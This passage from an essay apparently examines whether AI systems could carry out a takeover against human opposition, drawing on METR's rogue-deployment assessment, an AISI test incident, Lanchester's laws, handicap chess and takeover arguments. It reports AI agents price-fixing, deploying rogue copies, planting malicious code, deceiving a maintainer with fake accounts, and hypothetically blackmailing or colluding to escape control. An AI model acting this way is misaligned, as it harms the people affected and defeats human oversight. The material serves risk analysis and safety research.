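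Bargaining is partly cooperative, which makes it hard to use as a test of how well AI systems beat opponents. In a competition that researchers at MIT described in 2025, people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators tended to reach more agreements, while dominant ones took a larger share of what was being divided. A negotiator could therefore score well by cooperating with the other side or by beating it.

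Andon Labs runs two tests that come closer to a matched pair. In Vending-Bench 2, an AI agent manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents do the same job for the same length of time at the same location and compete for customers. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any earlier model when working alone, and that in the Arena it recruited its rivals into a price-fixing scheme and directed them to expensive suppliers. This suggests that an agent trained largely on useful work can find ways of dealing with rivals that nobody specifically taught it.

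Comparing the two versions still doesn't show how much harder rivals make the task, because four agents that share the same customers will each earn less even if they all run their businesses perfectly. The single-agent version also has opponents, since some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat the agent.

### AI agents inside AI companies

The staff of the company that built an AI system are best placed to oppose a takeover at its beginning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents working inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models.

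METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's progress report of June 2026, the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the middle claim, because the same agents could probably start a rogue deployment but couldn't sustain it once people were looking for it. METR based this judgement on its own tests, information from the companies, and an exercise in which people deliberately tested one company's defences. It did not run many rogue deployments and count how many survived. Companies could also withdraw without an announcement, and METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering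 claims that were hard to defend or not central to its assessment.

The limits may not have lasted. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and does not repeat the earlier exercise. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown more than fivefold in the roughly nine months since the early 2026 findings, so the agents of December 2026 may well be able to do things that those of March could not.

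The companies may also have become less able to notice a rogue deployment. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If so, an investigation that would have succeeded in March might now take longer or miss more.

### When a test reached real people

In July 2026 some AI agents took actions against real people during an AISI test. The agents had to solve a nearly impossible cybersecurity challenge, and the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block harmful behaviour. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It then found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).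 Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Alspach (2026) points out in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some of those agents found and used what it had left behind.

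The institute reports no real-world harm. People stopped the activity in stages, though none of them was watching the agents work. The attack on the software project depended on a human maintainer's approval. The institute's staff noticed the data transfers and investigated, and the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

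The incident is ambiguous evidence about opposition. The agents met ordinary people who did not know that an AI system was trying to deceive them, and as far as anyone knows the agents still did no damage. But they were not trying to take power or even to stay hidden for long. The institute had not expected them to be so persistent, and it is unsure whether they understood that the people were real. An agent that expected an investigation might have avoided the data transfers that exposed this one.

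It also shows that the people in charge of an AI system can start opposing it too late. The institute had experts, full access to its own records and strong reasons to be careful, but it had not built its monitoring to watch tests in progress. Until somebody noticed the transfers, the agents were effectively working without active defenders, much like Mythos Preview in the simulated networks.

### The missing comparison

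None of these tests isolates the effect of an opponent, which a test of the middle claim should do. METR's time horizons measure task length carefully, but few of the tasks include opponents. AISI's ranges have a known number of steps but no defenders, while every run in *Synthetic APTs* has a defender. The earlier study of dynamic cyber ranges comes closest because it compared attacks with and without a defender.

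The defender had no effect in some runs, but its largest effect, a 55% reduction in the agent's success rate, can be converted into a rough difference in task length. On a task exactly as long as the agent's 50% horizon, that reduction would lower the success rate from 50% to 22.5%. On METR's curve, with $\beta$ at 0.86, the agent would have the same success rate on an undefended task about 4.2 times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the agent's successors would make up that difference in seven or eight months.

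The worker's horizon was a hundred times shorter when any mistake meant exposure than when the worker could retry each step once. At the same pace of progress, closing a hundredfold gap would take about two years. Both estimates assume that performance against opponents improves as fast as performance on software tasks, which nobody has established. If some of the recent progress is better recovery from mistakes, the delay could be longer.

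Even the study of dynamic ranges leaves the comparison incomplete. Nobody seems to have timed skilled people on the same networks with a defender present, so the defended task may take people longer as well as being harder for AI. The study's defenders could expel an attacker from a machine, but they couldn't arrest it, retrain it or change the law. A determined government might cause a cut much larger than 55%, and a small firm with no security staff a much smaller one.

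A better experiment would use four versions of one network, two with a defender and two without. In one version of each pair, the attacker could continue after a mistake, while in the other its first serious mistake would end the run. In the undefended version that ends early, random faults could end the run at the same average rate as detection does in the defended one. Comparing these two versions would then show what an intelligent opponent adds beyond a lack of second chances. Timing skilled people on all four would show how much of the effect is already reflected in the time they take.

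Until someone runs such an experiment, a long time horizon is poor evidence either way about whether a system could carry out an equally long plan against resistance. A developer that relied on a hundredfold safety margin would be relying on a calculation about a hypothetical worker. In the closest actual measurement, the effect was much smaller and sometimes absent.

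## When superior ability or resources outweigh opposition

The attackers and defenders in that study were all AI agents, probably of similar ability. Opponents might hardly slow down a far more capable attacker. Some people who take the danger of takeover seriously therefore reply that opposition matters only between near equals, just as a grandmaster will beat a beginner however much the beginner wants to win.

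A chess grandmaster and a beginner start with the same pieces, but an AI system trying to take over would start with fewer weapons, less money and less legal authority than the governments opposing it, unless people had already handed these over. Whether superior ability could outweigh that opposition depends on how much extra ability it takes to make up for a shortage of resources.

### Ten against a hundred

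During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple answers to this question for battles. Suppose one side has $A$ fighters and the other has $B$. Let $a$ be the quality of the first side's fighters, meaning how quickly each puts opponents out of action, and let $b$ be the same for the second side.

If fighters can take on only one opponent at a time, as with swords in a narrow pass, the larger side's extra fighters have to wait their turn. Each side's strength is then its quality multiplied by its numbers, and the sides are equal when $aA=bB$. Under this rule, called Lanchester's linear law, ten fighters can match a hundred if each of the ten is 10 times as good.

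If everyone can shoot at everyone, as with rifles in the open, each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many opponents are shooting:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bB,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-aA.$$

It follows that $aA^2$ and $bB^2$ both shrink at the rate $2abAB$, so the difference between them never changes. The sides are equal when

$$aA^2=bB^2.$$

Under Lanchester's square law, ten fighters must each be 100 times as effective as an opponent to match a hundred, because the larger side fires ten times as many shots at a tenth as many targets.

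Under the square law, opponents are also easier to defeat if they fail to combine. If the hundred arrive in two groups of 50, one after the other, the ten need to be only 50 times as good, because $50^2+50^2$ is half of $100^2$. If they arrive in ten groups of ten, being 10 times as good is enough. Rome's neighbours often made this mistake by fighting it separately. An AI system that could keep governments from acting together would need much less superiority than one that faced them all at once.

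Lanchester's equations leave out most of what decides real wars, including surprise, supplies, terrain and surrender. They assume that each side knows where the other is and that they fight until one has nobody left. They also treat each side's quality as a fixed number, so neither side can learn during the fight. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the square law fitted American losses at Iwo Jima well, but later attempts to fit either law to other battles have had mixed results. A takeover might also involve little fighting, and having more defenders doesn't help if none of them notices it. The laws are most useful as a warning that being somewhat better than the opposition may be far from enough.

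### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess allows a more direct test because one player can start with fewer pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free program, is far stronger than any human at ordinary chess. Volunteers have trained versions of it to play at a handicap, and by December 2025 these versions had played more than a million games online. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

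Versions of the chess engine Leela that start without a piece have beaten some of the best players in the world at fast speeds. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, a leading specialist in fast chess, played 16 games against a version that started without a knight. He had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He won one, drew two and lost 13, according to Kaufman, whom Guier (2025) quotes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games. Nakamura then played a version without a rook and lost by 9.5 to 4.5, as Kaufman (2025) reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

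In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest players in the world, won by 20 to 14.

Results differ in slower games. In November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem for games with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares these games with earlier fast ones. The table gives the approximate rating a human would need to score evenly against Leela. International masters are usually rated around 2400, grandmasters around 2500 or above, and the world's best players above 2700.

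| Leela's handicap | Time for each human player | Rating needed for an even score | Evidence |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2900 | 59 games against top-50 players |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2300–2400 | 31 games in Jerusalem |
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2600 | Mostly an estimate, with two games in Jerusalem |
| Queen for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 2600 | More than 400 games |
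| Queen | A few minutes | Just under 2400 | Experience from many online games |

Leela moved quickly in all these games, so the longer ones gave extra time only to the human. That time was worth nearly 600 rating points with a rook handicap. A player who would score 50% against Leela in the fast games could expect to score about 97% in the slow ones.

The chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* that fast games prove nothing because players make silly mistakes in them too easily. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster playing fast is about as good as an ordinary strong club player with half an hour. Both seem to have a point. Slow play removes much of Leela's advantage, but a program that can give rook odds to an international master in a long game is still overcoming a serious shortage of resources. In 2024 an earlier version, starting without a knight,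 played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. It won 14 games, drew two and lost two, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

Leela wins these games by avoiding exchanges and keeping the board complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some lost despite scoring 90% or more. The defenders started well ahead, but they could make fewer mistakes than they might have expected.

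Part of this skill is specific to human opponents. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network, in which a version of Leela usually played a piece down against a program that imitates human play. Leela's search then looks for moves that a human is likely to answer badly. These networks are much stronger at a handicap than Leela with a simple adjustment. Like the program that learned to beat KataGo, they gained a great deal from training against a good imitation of their opponent.

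People can practise too. Xiong credited his earlier games against the queen-handicap version with helping him win. A strong amateur who commented on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online results, lost his first few games against Leela without its queen, but after about 70 games had won more than half. According to the analysis, the online data probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning easily tend to stop or switch to a smaller handicap. The Jerusalem results are more reliable in this respect, since the players competed in person for prize money.

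All these handicaps are small compared with being outnumbered ten to one. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points, excluding the king, and the queen is worth 9, so playing without a queen puts Leela at a disadvantage of 39 to 30, or 1.3 to 1. Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights, a disadvantage of about 1.4 to 1. He explained that Leela soon had so few pieces left that he could check each of its possible moves for danger. One near-beginner's win is weak evidence, but it suggests that even enormous skill can fail when a player has too few resources.

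An AI system attempting a takeover also has to win, whereas humanity could settle for a draw. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw against the chess engine Leela by repeating moves, because it usually allowed this while it was still far behind. They kept playing because a draw didn't help them win the prize. People defending against an AI system might be happy with a stalemate lasting a few decades, although circumstances would probably change in that time.

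### Small armies with many allies

History seems to offer examples of groups overcoming much larger handicaps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, argued in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region quickly with only modest advantages in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel, horses and some guns, but their advantage was far smaller than a modern army's would have been.

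Historians such as Matthew Restall point out that tens of thousands of local people who resented Aztec rule, most famously the Tlaxcalans, fought alongside Cortés at the siege of the capital. Shortly before the siege, smallpox had killed many of the defenders, including an emperor. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed an earlier emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

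Allies can greatly reduce the advantage in quality that a small force needs under Lanchester's square law. If 1,000 invaders faced 100,000 defenders in the open, each invader would have to be 10,000 times as effective as a defender to match them. If 99,000 local people joined the invaders, the numbers would be equal and any advantage in quality would be enough to win. Allies can also help a force recover from defeat. Cortés lost hundreds of men escaping from the Aztec capital in 1520, but he survived to try again because his allies in Tlaxcala took him in.

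Disease explains Kokotajlo's third case less well. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. People there had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But taking a network of ports was a smaller conquest than bringing down an empire, as Cortés and Pizarro each did.

A list of famous conquests exaggerates how often such expeditions succeed, because people tend to remember the successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez went ashore in Florida with about 300 men and equipment similar to that of the successful expeditions, and only four of the men are known to have survived. A list of attempted coups is also selective, since it leaves out the officers who decided not to attempt one.

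The conquests are weak evidence that a few hundred superior agents can defeat millions of united opponents, and better evidence that the opponents may not be united. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy, and in the short run they were right. An AI system could likewise look for governments, companies or political movements that would rather use it against their rivals than join those rivals in opposing it.

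### An army of ordinary workers

An AI system might not stay outnumbered. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them was brilliant. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems with roughly human ability somehow all work together to overthrow humanity.

His main premise is that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research to make better use of them,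 so there might soon be billions of copies.

Karnofsky thinks that switching off the computers would make things harder for the AI systems but wouldn't stop them. They could get people to rent property and servers for them through persuasion, payment or blackmail. They could also stay where they were and pretend to still be doing their jobs. Once they had somewhere safe, they could build weapons or hack into other people's until they were ready to fight openly. He expects companies to create most of these AI systems, because doing so would be profitable, and to put some of them in charge of robots and military equipment.

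Karnofsky's argument answers the objection about numbers, and it doesn't depend on any system seeing further ahead than a clever person. But hundreds of millions of copies are not equivalent to as many soldiers, because they need large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and at first they would have few ways to act outside a computer. Each human they recruited could report them. Copies of one system may also share its weaknesses, so a trick that stopped one might stop them all.

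The premise that the AI copies would all work together matters even more. Asked whether a balance of power would keep any one side from winning, Karnofsky answers that the outcome depends on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of humans. This follows if every AI system is on the same side. But if 180 million of 300 million copies rebelled and 120 million stayed loyal to people, the rebels' advantage over the loyal copies would be only 1.5 to 1, or 2.25 to 1 when the square law applies, and the people would also have their armies, factories and power stations. His numbers are frightening mainly because he assumes the defenders can't rely on AI systems of their own.

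### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman (2022) assume nearly the opposite. They argue that the relevant contest is between an AI system that makes long-term plans and people who have powerful AI tools with only short-term goals. A takeover would then require systems with long-term goals to be so much more useful than short-term tools that anyone who relied on the tools would fall badly behind. It would not be enough for an AI system to be able to beat humanity as it is today.

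Handicap chess shows how much a computer's help matters. Nakamura had to play without it. If he had been allowed to consult an ordinary chess program, he would have won nearly every game in which he started a knight ahead, mostly by copying the program's moves. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, though the human probably no longer adds anything.

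They also doubt that AI systems' greatest advantage will be in long-term planning. The further ahead a prediction looks, the more it depends on details nobody can know, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They compare this to weather forecasting. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, they grow about 1,000-fold in 20 days, so measurements 1,000 times as accurate keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer. They expect politics and business to be similar, so AI would improve on human engineers more than on human chief executives.

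In tests at military enlistment, Swedish men who later headed companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Those who became doctors scored about 1.2 above it, although the executives earned three times as much. If quick and accurate thinking were the key to running large organisations, one would expect the executives to have scored higher. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares people within the ordinary human range, so we can infer little from it about a system that thinks much faster than anyone, remembers everything it reads and can attend a thousand meetings at once.

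Unpredictability can also help the stronger side. When the chess engine Leela plays without a rook, it starts without a worked-out way to win. It makes the position complicated and then handles the complications better than its opponent does. Similarly, a planner that can foresee events only ten weeks ahead can make a new plan every week, and will have an advantage over opponents who can foresee only five. Barak and Edelman's argument holds up better for plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, because no amount of skill will make those work. However, one reader commented on their essay that an AI system needs to find only one long plan that works.

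Some of Barak and Edelman's assumptions about AI have not lasted. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. Since 2024 developers have used it widely to train language models to reason, write software and act as agents. Barak and Edelman also described the AI systems of the time as only partly able to do short-term work, and expected AI to overtake people at software engineering and hacking over the next few decades. Four years later, AI agents can finish programming tasks that take a person about a week and take over undefended simulated company networks.

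Short-term tools have also become harder to distinguish from long-term planners, because the same model can now correct a line of code or run a simulated business for a year, depending on its instructions. Barak and Edelman suggested that developers might extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, which may still be possible. But defenders probably can't rely on developers' inability to build more ambitious systems to keep their tools safe.

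The claim that skill yields less as the world becomes less predictable has held up better, but partly because hardly anyone has tested it. Success at week-long programming tasks is little evidence of skill at ten-year strategies.

### When both sides have the technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more concrete case for the defenders in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI system quietly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin objects that the leading system gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today. He argues that a world able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as happens in the scenario, could also defend itself against disease.

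He estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Warning people as soon as they were infected could cut it by another factor of 3, and strengthening their immune systems by another 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. In a population without immunity, someone with measles infects about 15 others on average. These measures would lower that number to 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

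Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If everyone had AI systems that find flaws in code, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software. Someone facing an extremely persuasive AI system could use a slightly less capable one of their own to point out its tricks. He thinks it might be enough at first to give such help to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

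Defenses don't have to work perfectly to deter an attack. Buterin expects that even a good chance of partial failure would discourage an AI system that already held a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose. His argument is weaker for a system that expected its developers to replace it.

Because the defenders already have more people, money and equipment, they may be able to resist a more capable attacker with only enough AI help to avoid wasting that advantage. This is the best answer to the view that superior ability makes opposition irrelevant, but it depends on the defenders having that help when they need it.

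### Slow, disloyal or far behind

Defenders may be slow to use what they have. Buterin concedes that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. If his 18-fold reduction in transmission applied in only half of the encounters in which people might infect each other, someone with a disease as infectious as measles would still infect about eight others instead of 15. To stop the outbreak, the measures would have to cover about 99% of encounters, or about 71% for a disease that normally spreads to three people.

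An attacker can choose where to strike and needs its new technology to work only there, whereas a government may need to refit millions of buildings. Buterin answers that if the strongest AI system can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings by then. His answer is reasonable about the technology, but the second strongest system would still need permission from the buildings' owners, which an attacker wouldn't ask for.

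The defenders' AI systems may also not be on their side. Karnofsky thinks a revolt would be especially likely to succeed if it included the systems people were relying on for help. A person who copies a chess program's moves will lose if the program picks losing moves, and may not notice until it is too late. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* raises a related worry about using AI systems to do safety research, since people must work hard to tell good research from research that only looks good. More advice may not make people safer if they can't check it.

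Some AI systems could be disloyal while others are not. Systems from different developers could check each other's work, and one that reported a plot would spoil it. They would be less useful as checks if they had learned from the same data by similar methods and ended up with similar aims. Systems with different aims might also make a deal at people's expense.

Finally, one side may be too far ahead for its opponents to stop. Buterin himself writes that defence becomes unrealistic when nobody else comes close to keeping up with the leading actor. At the recent pace of progress on software tasks, a developer with a six-month lead would have systems with time horizons about three times as long as its rivals', and with a two-year lead, about a hundred times as long. That longer horizon need not give a hundredfold advantage in a contest. But if progress speeds up, the same lead in months becomes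 a larger lead in ability.

Buterin therefore wants several developers to stay close in capability, as many people as possible to have good defensive tools, and the most dangerous research to slow down. These aims can conflict, since spreading capable systems also gives more people the means to attack. But he worries more about a single dominant system, because nobody could resist it if its developers had misjudged it.

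A government that suspected the strongest AI system of planning a takeover could turn to other copies of that system for help. They would be the most capable helpers, but they might share its aims. A rival developer's system would be weaker but more likely to be independent. The narrower the gap in capability, the less the government would give up by choosing the rival's system.
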